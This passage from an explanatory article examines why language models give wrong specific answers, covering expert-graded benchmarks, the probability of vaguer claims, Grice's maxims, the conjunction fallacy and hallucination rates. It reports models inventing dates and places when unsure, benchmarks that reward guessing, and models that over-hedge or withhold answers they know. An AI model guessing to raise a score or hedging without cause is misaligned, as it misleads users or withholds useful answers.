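| Intermediate | 22 | 3.00 | 3.65 |
| Difficult | 13 | 3.31 | 3.49 |

Between easy and difficult questions, the model's score fell by 0.69 points and the specialists' score fell by 0.24. If physicians had simply marked every answer to a difficult question more harshly, the two drops should have been about the same. But the model did worst on the intermediate questions, so its scores did not fall steadily with difficulty, and the team ran no significance tests on such small groups.

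Dennstädt and colleagues have published all the questions, answers and ratings, so someone could score each question for specificity and repeat the ALDbench comparison on both the model's answers and the specialists'. If specific questions lowered both sets of ratings equally, the cause would more likely be the questions or the graders than the model.

Difficulty doesn't always lower ratings. In *Chatbot assistance in precision oncology treatment decision-making*, two physicians gave a chatbot's answers similar scores whether the cases were ambiguous or straightforward (p = 0.99). They used a three-point scale and most scores were high, which left little room for a difference.

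### Questions for patients and for clinicians

Safwan, Karam and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models as an information resource*, tested whether models do worse on questions from specialists than on questions from patients. The questions were about functional hypothalamic amenorrhea, a condition in which periods stop because of stress, undereating or heavy exercise. They wrote 11 questions for patients and 15 for clinicians. Three experts rated each answer as accurate and complete, accurate but incomplete, or inaccurate, without knowing which model had written it. A fourth expert settled disagreements.

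Three chatbots answered both sets: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini. Adding up their results gives this:

| Rating | Patient questions | Clinician questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 20 (61%) | 27 (60%) |
| Accurate but incomplete | 5 (15%) | 11 (24%) |
| Inaccurate | 8 (24%) | 7 (16%) |

The clinician questions got slightly fewer inaccurate answers, though chance could easily explain the difference. They also got more answers that were accurate but incomplete. Some experts might have marked those 11 answers down on ALDbench's single accuracy scale, whereas the three-way rating separates inaccuracy from incompleteness.

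The intended reader is a poor guide to specificity, though, because even a broad-sounding question for clinicians can get a specific false number. One of the clinician questions was "How common is FHA?" (the abbreviation for the condition), which any patient might ask. Gemini replied that it affects about 30% of women of reproductive age and 1.62 million women in the United States. These figures can't both be right, since 30% of American women of that age would be around 20 million. ChatGPT 3.5 and OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, gave 20–35% as the condition's share of *secondary amenorrhea cases*, so Gemini may have applied a similar figure to the wrong group.

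Answers to narrow questions about familiar material can also get excellent ratings, even when they come from an old model. *The utility of generative artificial intelligence Chatbot (ChatGPT)* reports a test of ChatGPT 3.5 on 40 focused factual prompts based on topics from an anaesthesiology exam. The median expert score for its answers was 6 out of 6, and only three answers contained significant inaccuracies. The facts that anaesthetists learn for exams appear in many textbooks, unlike most growth rates for thin films.

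None of these researchers measured how often the facts appear in training data. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) comes closest, by comparing newly written questions with published ones. Accuracy on the new questions was not significantly different from the 98.4% on the published ones, which makes it less likely that the models had memorised the published questions. But a new question can be about a very well-known fact, so the comparison is little evidence about the effect of rarity.

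### Questions that call for a number

A study of Fermi problems appears to match ALDbench almost exactly. These are estimation puzzles, such as how far the sea would rise if the ice caps melted. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, divided 556 of them into "standard" and "specific" questions and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.511 on the standard questions and 0.467 on the specific ones. All three models did worse on the specific questions with every prompt the team tried.

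The scores came from a formula, with no human graders:

score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ × |log₁₀(model's answer ÷ reference answer)|)

An answer that is off by a factor of 10 scores two-thirds, and one that is off by a factor of 1,000 scores zero. A gap of 0.044 in score therefore corresponds to an extra error of about 0.13 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.4. That is small compared with the models' usual errors, since a score of 0.5 means an answer is off by a factor of about 30.

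However, Liu's team used "specific" in an unusual sense. They instructed GPT-3.5 to label a question standard only if it was clear, neutral and concise. All other questions went into the specific group, labelled "nonstandard" in the prompt. One standard question is what fraction of the sun's energy output reaches the Earth. One specific question is how many golf balls in the oceans would raise the water enough to cover all land. Both require a single number, so they are about equally specific in the ordinary sense, but the golf-ball question is less clear and takes more steps to answer.

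The published averages for GPT-4 are also inconsistent. Standard questions make up 45% of the total, so scores of 0.511 on standard questions and 0.467 on specific ones should give an overall score of about 0.487, but the paper reports 0.466. Llama 3's averages have the same problem, and for both models the "specific" scores are almost identical to the overall scores. The team may have entered overall scores in the wrong column. If so, GPT-4's score on specific questions would be about 0.43, and the gap between standard and specific questions would be nearly twice as large as reported.

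In *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating numerical specificity. They used a database of medical findings to generate short multiple-choice questions. Numerical questions asked for the range that contains a statistic, such as how often people with a disorder have a certain symptom. Semantic questions asked which symptoms or other features are most common in a disorder. Models could also choose "I do not know", and the team excluded those replies when calculating accuracy.

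| Model | Numerical questions | Semantic questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.7% | 68.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61.3% | 68.7% |

Claude declined to answer 36% of the numerical questions but only 5% of the semantic ones. If declining counted as a failure, Claude would score 39% on the numerical questions and 63% on the semantic ones, and GPT-4 would score 55% and 67%.

These scores came from an answer key, so experts' preference for detail can't explain the gap. The gap is good evidence that these two models, both from 2024 or earlier, had learned less about medical quantities than about medical associations. But the two kinds of question weren't equally easy to guess, because semantic questions could have several correct options and gave partial credit. Rarity probably matters too, because far more texts mention that a disease causes fever than give the percentage of patients who get one.

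In expert-graded studies of patient information, answers to questions about quantities don't stand out as less accurate. *Evaluating large language models in patient education* (2026) reports accuracy scores out of 5 for answers about PAO, a hip operation. Answers to "How long does PAO surgery take?" averaged 4 for ChatGPT and 3 for Gemini, while answers to the much broader question about risks and complications averaged 4 and 2. ChatGPT used 123 words on the duration and 918 on the risks, so the broader question also left far more room for mistakes.

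Other differences between topics follow no clear rule. In *Physician Perspectives on ChatGPT-4o as a Patient Resource for Abdominal Cancer Surgeries*, answers about adverse outcomes had the highest average accuracy rating (3.83) and those about staging and treatment had the lowest (3.29). *The use of different artificial intelligence-powered chatbots to answer questions* (2026), on dental implants, reports no significant difference in quality between question categories (p = 0.606).

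### When the grading is at fault

Errors in a benchmark or its grading can lower a model's scores on narrow questions. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists at Yale and elsewhere re-examined six benchmarks whose questions each have one definite answer. On the three drawn from public exercises and exams, they checked 152 apparent failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and traced 148 to faulty questions, wrong reference answers or bad grading, and only four to the model.

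In one case the reference answer for the tension in a rope was √6P/18. The model's answer, P/(3√6), is the same quantity, but the scoring program gave it zero. Other questions left out an assumption needed to solve them, as ALDbench's question about MoS2 arguably does.

GPT-5.6-Sol's published score on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, was 32.3%. On the 56 problems that the physicists re-examined, it scored 82.6% before they changed any of the wording and 87.5% after they repaired or dropped the flawed ones. For the four benchmarks with the most questions to check, Ansari and colleagues looked only at questions where every attempt had been marked wrong, so they would have missed wrong answers that graders had accepted. The corrected scores may therefore be somewhat too high. Even so, a current model can clearly answer many very specific questions correctly.

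Physics problems have an advantage because a solver can work out the answer from the question. Nobody can reliably deduce the growth per cycle of a film in a particular reactor, so a model has to have read the number or looked it up. A grader can't confirm it with a few lines of algebra either.

Even experts find answers to harder questions harder to check. The physicians in the flashcard study could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. Philipp and colleagues report that the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Physicians also had to mark an answer incorrect if it was "too vague to establish correctness", so a true but generic answer would lower the accuracy score.

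### How far the materials-science result generalises

Nobody in these studies varied specificity and held the other four properties fixed:

| Study | What varied | What may have changed with it | Where scores were lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ Open* audit | Openness | Number of claims, dubious assumptions | Open-ended questions |
| EPRI | Openness | Ease of checking, difficulty | Open-ended questions |
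| Philipp and colleagues | Difficulty | Rarity, ease of checking | Hard questions |
| Dennstädt and colleagues | Difficulty | Rarity, specificity | Intermediate questions |
| Safwan and colleagues | Intended reader | Specificity, difficulty, rarity | No clear difference |
| Liu and colleagues | Clarity and concision | Difficulty, rarity | Unclear questions |
| Avnat and colleagues | Numerical or semantic answer | Rarity, chance of guessing right | Numerical questions |
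| Ansari and colleagues | Quality of questions and grading | Difficulty, as flawed questions dropped out | Original versions |

The ALDbench result doesn't apply to all specific questions. Models can do very well on narrow questions when the fact is common or the answer can be worked out, and open-ended questions often get worse ratings than closed ones. The result is more likely to hold in fields that resemble ALD, where specific questions ask for measured values that few texts report and experts grade free-form answers without an agreed key. Avnat's figures support part of this, since models did worse on numerical questions even without human graders. But no one has yet shown in another field that experts give answers lower accuracy ratings because the questions are more specific.

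## Why a vaguer claim is more likely to be true

The evidence on specific questions is mixed, but one link between detail and error is certain, because it follows from the laws of probability. A claim A entails a claim B if B is true in every situation in which A is true. "Einstein was born on 14 March 1879" entails "Einstein was born in 1879", for example. Whenever A entails B,

P(A) ≤ P(B),

where P stands for probability. B can be true either together with A or without it, so

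P(B) = P(A) + P(B without A),

and the last term can't be negative.

Suppose someone half remembers Einstein's date of birth and gives 14 March 1879 a 60% chance, other days in 1879 a total of 25%, the rest of the nineteenth century 10% and all other dates 5%. The full date then has a 60% chance of being right, the year 85% and the century 95%.

In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but the first such pictures were nearly two decades old. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, point out that Bard could have written that the telescope "has taken pictures of exoplanets". This vaguer claim is true, and it follows from the original one.

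A claim that only sounds vaguer may be no more likely to be true. "Einstein was an academic in 1905" sounds less specific than "Einstein published a paper on relativity in 1905", but the first claim doesn't follow from the second, and it is false because he was working in a patent office. Goren and colleagues had language models rewrite claims in steps, with each version meant to be less specific than the previous one and to follow from it. They checked 582 steps by hand and found that 560 met both conditions. Another 15 changed a different part of the claim, and 7 didn't follow from the previous step.

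### Answers with many details

An answer that makes several claims is entirely correct only if all of them are true. For two claims,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

The second factor is at most 1, so adding a claim cannot make the whole answer more likely to be correct. Goren and colleagues give the example of a sentence describing Amelia Earhart as an American aviator born on July 24, 1897. If a model has a 99% chance of being right about her nationality, 99% about her profession and 80% about the date, and these chances are independent, the whole sentence has a 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 78% chance of being correct.

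Long answers contain many claims. If an answer gives ten independent details, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%. With twenty such details, it is about 36%.

Details are often not independent. A model that has confused Amelia Earhart with another pilot will probably get several facts wrong at once. If each of ten details has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is between 50% and 95%. It is 95% if the details are always either all true or all false, and 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50% if no two errors ever occur together.

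The expected share of true claims is 95% in every case. Dependence between claims changes only whether the errors are concentrated in a few answers or spread across many. A grader who counts true claims would give the same average score either way, but one who gives the top mark only to flawless answers could award it anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time.

### Measuring what a vague answer gives up

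If truth were all that mattered, trivial answers such as "in the past" would be the best ones. To measure what such answers lose, Goren and colleagues count how many things a claim could be about. Their formula for the information in a claim *c* is

I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| ÷ log|E|.

Here |E| is the number of things of the same type as the claim's subject, and |E_c| is the number that fit the description. For "Alan Turing was born in London", |E| is the number of people in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and |E_c| is the number of those people who were born in London:

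I(born in London) = 1 − log 20,313 ÷ log 12,352,844 ≈ 0.39

I(born in England) = 1 − log 135,340 ÷ log 12,352,844 ≈ 0.28

A claim that fits everyone, such as "Turing was a person", scores 0, and one that fits only a single person scores 1. Replacing "London" with "England" removes about 30% of the information and makes the number of people who fit nearly seven times as large. Ellinger and Groh's score for dates uses the same formula, with days in place of people.

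The idea goes back to the philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), who identified the content of a sentence with the possibilities it rules out in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. They imagined a census of a community with three inhabitants that records only whether each person is male or female, and young or old. Each inhabitant has one of four combinations, so there are 4³ = 64 possible results. "The first is a young man and the second is a young woman" leaves 4 of these results open, while "The first is a woman" leaves 32.

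One of their two measures of information is

inf = −log₂ P,

where P is the probability of the sentence before anyone has looked at the evidence. If all 64 results are equally likely, the first sentence has a probability of 1/16 and carries 4 bits of information. The second has a probability of 1/2 and carries 1 bit. On this definition a sentence can only become more informative by becoming less probable.

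The formula from Goren and colleagues rescales this measure. If everyone in the database is equally likely to be the person in question, then P = |E_c| ÷ |E|, and dividing −log P by log|E| gives I(c).

Goren and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption of equal likelihood, known as a uniform prior, is a simplification. Carnap and Bar-Hillel also used equal weights to simplify calculations, but rejected them as a final method because they make learning from experience impossible. With equal weights, finding that the first two inhabitants in the census are young would leave the chance that the third is young at exactly 1/2, regardless of how many young people one might expect there.

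The score also depends on what the reader already knows, as it did with the window of years for Einstein's birthday. For a reader who already knows that Turing was born in England, the relevant group is the 135,340 people born there. "Born in England" then scores 0, and "born in London" scores only 0.16.

The counts are also imperfect. When a human annotator estimated them independently for 100 claims, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.80 with those from Wikidata. But they differed by 0.11 on average, almost as much as the gap between the scores for London and England. The measure is probably more useful for comparing large sets of claims than for judging a single claim.

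The information in a long answer is also hard to add up. Goren and colleagues remove duplicate claims and sum the scores of the rest, but Carnap and Bar-Hillel showed that inf adds up only when claims are independent. "Born in London" and "born in England" together give no more information than "born in London" alone. Two claims can also carry more information together than the sum of what each carries separately. If each leaves 32 of 64 possibilities open, each carries 1 bit, but if they have only one possibility in common, together they carry 6 bits.

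None of these measures depends on whether a claim is true. "Einstein was born in London" scores 0.39, the same as the true claim about Turing. A contradiction gets the highest score because it rules out every possibility. Carnap and Bar-Hillel described it as "too informative to be true". Some philosophers find this unacceptable. Luciano Floridi, for example, counts only true statements as information.

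A false statement can be more useful than a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200" is true, but the false statement would help the caterer much more. Probability and information don't measure how close a wrong answer is to the truth, so a scoring rule that combines them still needs a way to handle near misses.

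### How specific a cooperative speaker should be

People choose between vaguer and more specific claims in ordinary conversation. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) described maxims, or rules, that cooperative speakers follow. The first maxim of quantity is to be as informative as the conversation requires. The maxims of quality are not to say what you believe to be false or what you lack adequate evidence for.

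The maxims can clash. In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one wants to visit a friend on the way. He asks where the friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than he needs to plan a route. But naming a town without good evidence would violate the maxim of quality, so he can infer that the other person doesn't know which town.

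A vague answer from a cooperative speaker therefore also suggests that the speaker doesn't know a more specific one. Someone who knew the town and gave the same reply would mislead the listener without saying anything false. Grice also thought some maxims matter more than others, since people judge a long-winded speaker less harshly than one who says something he believes is false.

Grice's maxims suggest giving the most specific answer you have good evidence for, up to the level of detail the listener needs. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) applies this policy to language models. Its example is the cyclist Allan Peiper, who was born in the Australian state of Victoria. A model unsure of the state could answer "Australia", which is less informative but still true.

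A range such as "0.5 to 1.5 Å per cycle" is harder to interpret this way because it could reflect either the speaker's ignorance or real variation, and a cooperative expert would say which of the two it reflects.

### Why a detailed story can seem more probable

People don't always judge the vaguer claim to be more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 undergraduates. She is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second claim entails the first, so it can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

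This mistake is known as the conjunction fallacy, because it involves rating two claims joined by "and" as more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman wondered whether students had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", so they tried other versions:

| Version | Participants | Judged the detailed claim more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable claim | 142 | 85% |
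| Rate each claim from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate each, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which claim to bet on | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each claim, graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

Clearer wording and training in statistics both helped, but neither eliminated the error. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make it because they judge how well a claim fits the description instead of how probable it is. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so mentioning feminism improves the fit. When they left out the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone answered correctly.

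Experts also rated a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone. When Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, an average of 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. In another experiment, one group of forecasters, most of them professionals, put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. A second group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations at 0.47%.

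In the main reply, *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue that many people who seem to break the rules of probability are answering a different question. In everyday language, "probable" can mean "plausible" or "supported by the evidence". Listeners also expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant, which is another of Grice's maxims. The description of Linda would be irrelevant if the question were purely about mathematical probability, so participants may reasonably choose a meaning that makes use of it.

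To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the rule, as most people do. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who didn't know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave none of that kind. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also report that far fewer people break the rule when asked about frequencies, which they attribute to "frequency" being less ambiguous.

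This is good evidence that wording matters, although the sample was small and the students explained the word only after answering, so they may have been justifying their choice. The reply also doesn't explain all of the original experiments. In one, Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on the longer one. The question didn't mention probability or include a description of a person that students might have assumed was relevant, so at least part of the fallacy appears to be a genuine error.

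### When detail costs nothing

Giving more detail doesn't always add risk. Suppose A is the claim that gives Einstein's full date of birth and B is the claim that gives only the year. The gap between P(A) and P(B) is the chance that B is true and A is false, which is practically zero for someone reading his birth certificate. For that speaker, the full date is practically as likely to be true as the year and much more informative, so by Grice's maxims they should give it if the listener needs it.

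Even when a speaker is unsure, a vaguer answer is more likely to be true only if it could still be true when the specific one is wrong. Suppose a model says Einstein was born on 14 March 1879, with a 90% chance of being right and a 10% chance of having confused him with someone born in another century. The date, the year and the century are then all 90% likely to be right, so "in the nineteenth century" would be less detailed but no more likely to be true.

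The inequality applies only when one claim entails the other, as a narrow range entails any wider range that contains it. If a film's growth per cycle is probably close to 1 Å, "between 0.9 and 1.1 Å" is more likely to be true than "between 1.5 and 3 Å", even though the second range is much wider.

The inequality applies only when one claim entails the other, so it can't by itself explain why answers to specific questions got lower accuracy ratings in ALDbench. Consider an answer about the growth per cycle of magnesium oxide and an answer about which materials ALD can produce. Neither entails the other, so either could be more likely to be right. The inequality also doesn't conflict with the positive correlation between the answers' specificity and accuracy ratings in ALDbench, because those answers were about different subjects.

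## When models guess details and when they stay vague

Language models often give a full date of birth whether or not they have learned it, whereas a person who remembers only the year can give just the year. In longer answers, the usual complaint is that models are too vague. In ALDbench, for example, GPT-4o gave ranges where the experts wanted specific values. The evidence that models guess details in short answers is much better than the evidence that they stay vague in long ones.

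### Names that a model has never seen

Srinivas and colleagues tested how models complete sentences about people and companies that are missing from their training text. They took 4,492 facts, such as where a cyclist was born or where a company has its headquarters, and turned each into an unfinished sentence like "Allan Peiper was born in". They then replaced the real names with similar invented ones, so Peiper, an Australian cyclist, got a different Australian-sounding name.

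The models were from Pythia, a 2023 family of research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Pythia was trained on a single public collection of text, the Pile, so the team could look up how often a name occurred in it. The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

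The team found that the models' internal activity differed clearly between real and invented names. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activity just after the name. For models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probe ranked a real name above an invented one more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Another probe used the activity just before the missing words to predict whether the model would name a particular place or give a general description. Its predictions were no better than chance in the model's early layers but became accurate in the later ones.

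So the models carried information about both things, but their output didn't connect the two. Pythia overwhelmingly completed the sentences with specific names, whether the person was real or invented.

This could have resulted from a poor choice of first word, since a model that has started writing a town's name more or less has to finish it. To check, the team supplied the endings and compared the probabilities each model assigned to them. The larger models gave more probability to wrong specific endings than to correct generic ones, while the smallest models did the opposite. Adding a sentence or two of context strengthened the preference for specific endings. The team suspects that when the name was invented, the extra text, which still described the real person, was a distraction.

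The design accounts for part of this result, because an invented cyclist has no birthplace and almost any town counts as wrong. The generic endings, such as "his hometown" and "a region in his country", were also rather odd. Hardly anyone writes that a cyclist was born in his hometown, so a low probability for that ending may reflect awkward wording more than a preference for detail. "Australia" would have been a fairer generic ending.

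Unlike current assistants, Pythia was not trained to answer questions or admit ignorance, so the experiment can't show how often today's products invent a birthplace. It is more useful as evidence about why models invent such details. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that larger models favour specific endings because writing on the web, such as news and Wikipedia articles, is usually specific.

### The right year behind the wrong day

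Ellinger and Groh measured how much correct information these guesses can hide. They asked newer models for the birth and death dates of well-known people and compared the answers with Wikidata. They then cut every answer back to a coarser level and scored it again, so that "10 March 1879" became "1879". For three of the four models, the level that gave the best balance of correctness and detail was the year:

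| Model | Accuracy of the original answers | Accuracy when cut back to the year |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.36% | 74.53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.01% | 83.96% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.00% | 83.33% |

Some increase was certain, because a correct full date includes the correct year. Ministral's percentages correspond to 122 and 237 correct answers out of 318, so 115 of the 196 answers that originally failed, or about 59%, contained the right year. Luck can't explain much of this, because a model that knew only the right decade would guess the right year about one time in ten.

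Ministral had apparently learned many of the years but made its answers wrong by adding a day and month. A test that requires full dates would therefore greatly underestimate how much it had learned. Training it to answer "I don't know" whenever the full date is uncertain would remove the errors, but it would also remove the correct years.

The true gain is probably somewhat smaller. Wikidata has only a year or a century for some historical figures, and Ellinger and Groh counted any answer more precise than the reference as wrong because they couldn't verify the extra detail. If a model gave a full date where Wikidata had only a year, they marked the answer wrong at first and right once it was shortened, even if the full date was correct.

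Places show a similar but smaller effect. Shortening Ministral's answers to just the country raised its accuracy on places of birth and death from 44.09% to 63.78%. A country is also easier to get right than a year, because there are a limited number of countries and famous people cluster in a few of them.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, none of which is in autumn, when his birthday falls.

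They trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces false statements even if the text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid ones according to how probable the model finds them. If the classifier often fails, the model must often generate errors:

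error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − calibration error.

The misclassification rate applies to an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The calibration error measures a particular mismatch between the model's probabilities and the text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining.

A birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term of the formula subtracts almost nothing. If nothing in the text helps the model tell the right day from the others, it misclassifies close to half the statements, and nearly all its answers will be wrong. The season of a birthday has one right answer and three wrong ones, so the formula subtracts a third and the minimum error rate is lower. The theory therefore predicts the most errors for fine-grained facts that follow no pattern.

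Language models have the most trouble with rare facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They base this on a standard statistical method that uses the share of items seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. Many growth rates in ALD probably appear in only one paper, so models would have the same trouble with them as with obscure birthdays.

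Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Most of these tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns none, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. A generic answer usually scores no better than an abstention. "Sometime in autumn" gives some information about a birthday, but under a strict right-or-wrong rule only an exact date such as "September 30" can score.

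They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score below a passable answer containing made-up facts. To fix this, they propose stating a confidence target with each question. If the target is 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing is worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

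The mathematics is sound, but it only describes what a test-taker should do to maximise a score. Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring rules to see how much the guessing changed. Even when benchmarks ignore errors, developers may care about them for other reasons, such as losing customers.

### How often current models guess

If right-or-wrong tests settled the matter, leading models would all guess at similar rates, because their developers compete on many of the same benchmarks. They don't. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions in business, law, health and other fields. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the "hallucination rate" is

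wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. A rate of 50% means the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't get right, not half of all questions. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings. A few weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

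The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With these figures it is possible to work out roughly how each model's answers divide:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |

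Opus 5.5 answers about 7 more questions per 100 correctly than Carbon does, and about 13 more wrongly. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Argon may be too cautious. Carbon committed to an answer on about 12 more questions per 100 than Argon did, and the extra answers were right about four times in five. Some of that difference must come from Carbon's better knowledge, but Argon may also have withheld answers that it would have got right.

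Rates can change quickly between one company's models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on an earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the same questions.

The test counts a partial answer as a failure but not as a guess. A model that gives only the year instead of a full date would therefore lower its hallucination rate without improving its accuracy. Because the rate groups partial answers with abstentions, it can't show whether Gemini's low figures come from giving generic answers or from declining to answer.

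At least one major leaderboard now gives credit for not guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the firm's overall index, and a low hallucination rate makes up another 5%. By a rough calculation, a model with Carbon's results would gain index points from a guess only if the guess had more than about a 58% chance of being right. Other parts of the index still reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe. For example, HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions that makes up 10% of the index, is scored only on whether the answer matches.

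### Ranges, lists and caveats

No measure of long answers is as simple as a hallucination rate. Much of the evidence consists of users' impressions, and users who complain that an answer is "generic" can mean different things.

Horn (2026) complains in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic add small caveats and disagreements that the facts don't justify. His example is a reply from Claude Opus 5.5 that called a claim literally wrong but a weaker version of it plausible. The reply went further than hedging the claim and replaced it with a more generic one. This would be the right response to a doubtful claim, but Horn objects that the models do it whether or not the strong version is true. When the strong version is true, the weaker one is less informative and no more accurate.

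This is one user's impression, posted without any counts. A forum post, *Sophistication disinhibition relationship in language models*, suggests otherwise. A panel of three language models rated the style of various assistants, and more recent versions scored lower on formality and hedging. That comparison was also informal, since the author noticed the pattern by looking at charts. Both could be right if models now write less stiffly but still qualify claims too often.

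*Existentialist Slop* (Berard, 2026) mentions a *Harvard Business Review* study in which different models gave the same fashionable business advice, which the researchers called "trendslop". This advice is generic in that it is interchangeable. Interchangeable advice can still be quite specific, for instance if every model tells every firm to run a six-week pilot. But it is often vague as well, because advice that suits every firm can't depend on the details of any one of them.

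Long answers can also fail by leaving things out. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software, and Artificial Analysis attributes this to answers that more often omitted key facts. A grader with a list of required facts would mark down such an answer even if it contained nothing false or vague, much as the surgeons in the study of sunken breastbones could lower a reply's completeness score.

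Models don't always offer several possibilities when they have room to, a failing that Mass General Brigham researchers criticized in diagnoses. A model can also list options without choosing between them and still include invented details, as GPT-4o did when it listed fluorine sources in ALDbench.

The evidence should improve, because Artificial Analysis has begun to measure style. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* lists "Use of filler and generic language" among the traits it scores. But filler is a matter of wording. To find out whether long answers are generic in the sense that matters for accuracy ratings, someone would have to record how much each claim rules out.

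### What developers ask for

Some hedging is deliberate. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which outlines how the company intends its models to behave, listed "Express uncertainty" among the default behaviours, next to being "thorough but efficient". The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* shows that the later version keeps "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the lowest level in the document's hierarchy, and places "Do not lie" one level higher.

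The first Model Spec also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is sensible, but it doesn't settle when to hedge. Suppose the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. With a probability *p* of being right, a confident answer earns 4*p* on average, a hedged one earns 1 + 2*p*, and no answer earns 2. A confident answer scores highest when *p* is above 50%, and no answer scores highest when *p* is below 50%, so hedging is never the best choice. It becomes worthwhile only if the gaps between outcomes are uneven, for example if a confident wrong answer is much worse than a hedged one.

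The ranking also has no category for a true generic answer such as "1879", which is neither a hedge nor a refusal to answer. Kalai and colleagues count omitting details as one way to signal uncertainty, alongside hedging and asking questions, but they analyze only the choice between answering and abstaining.

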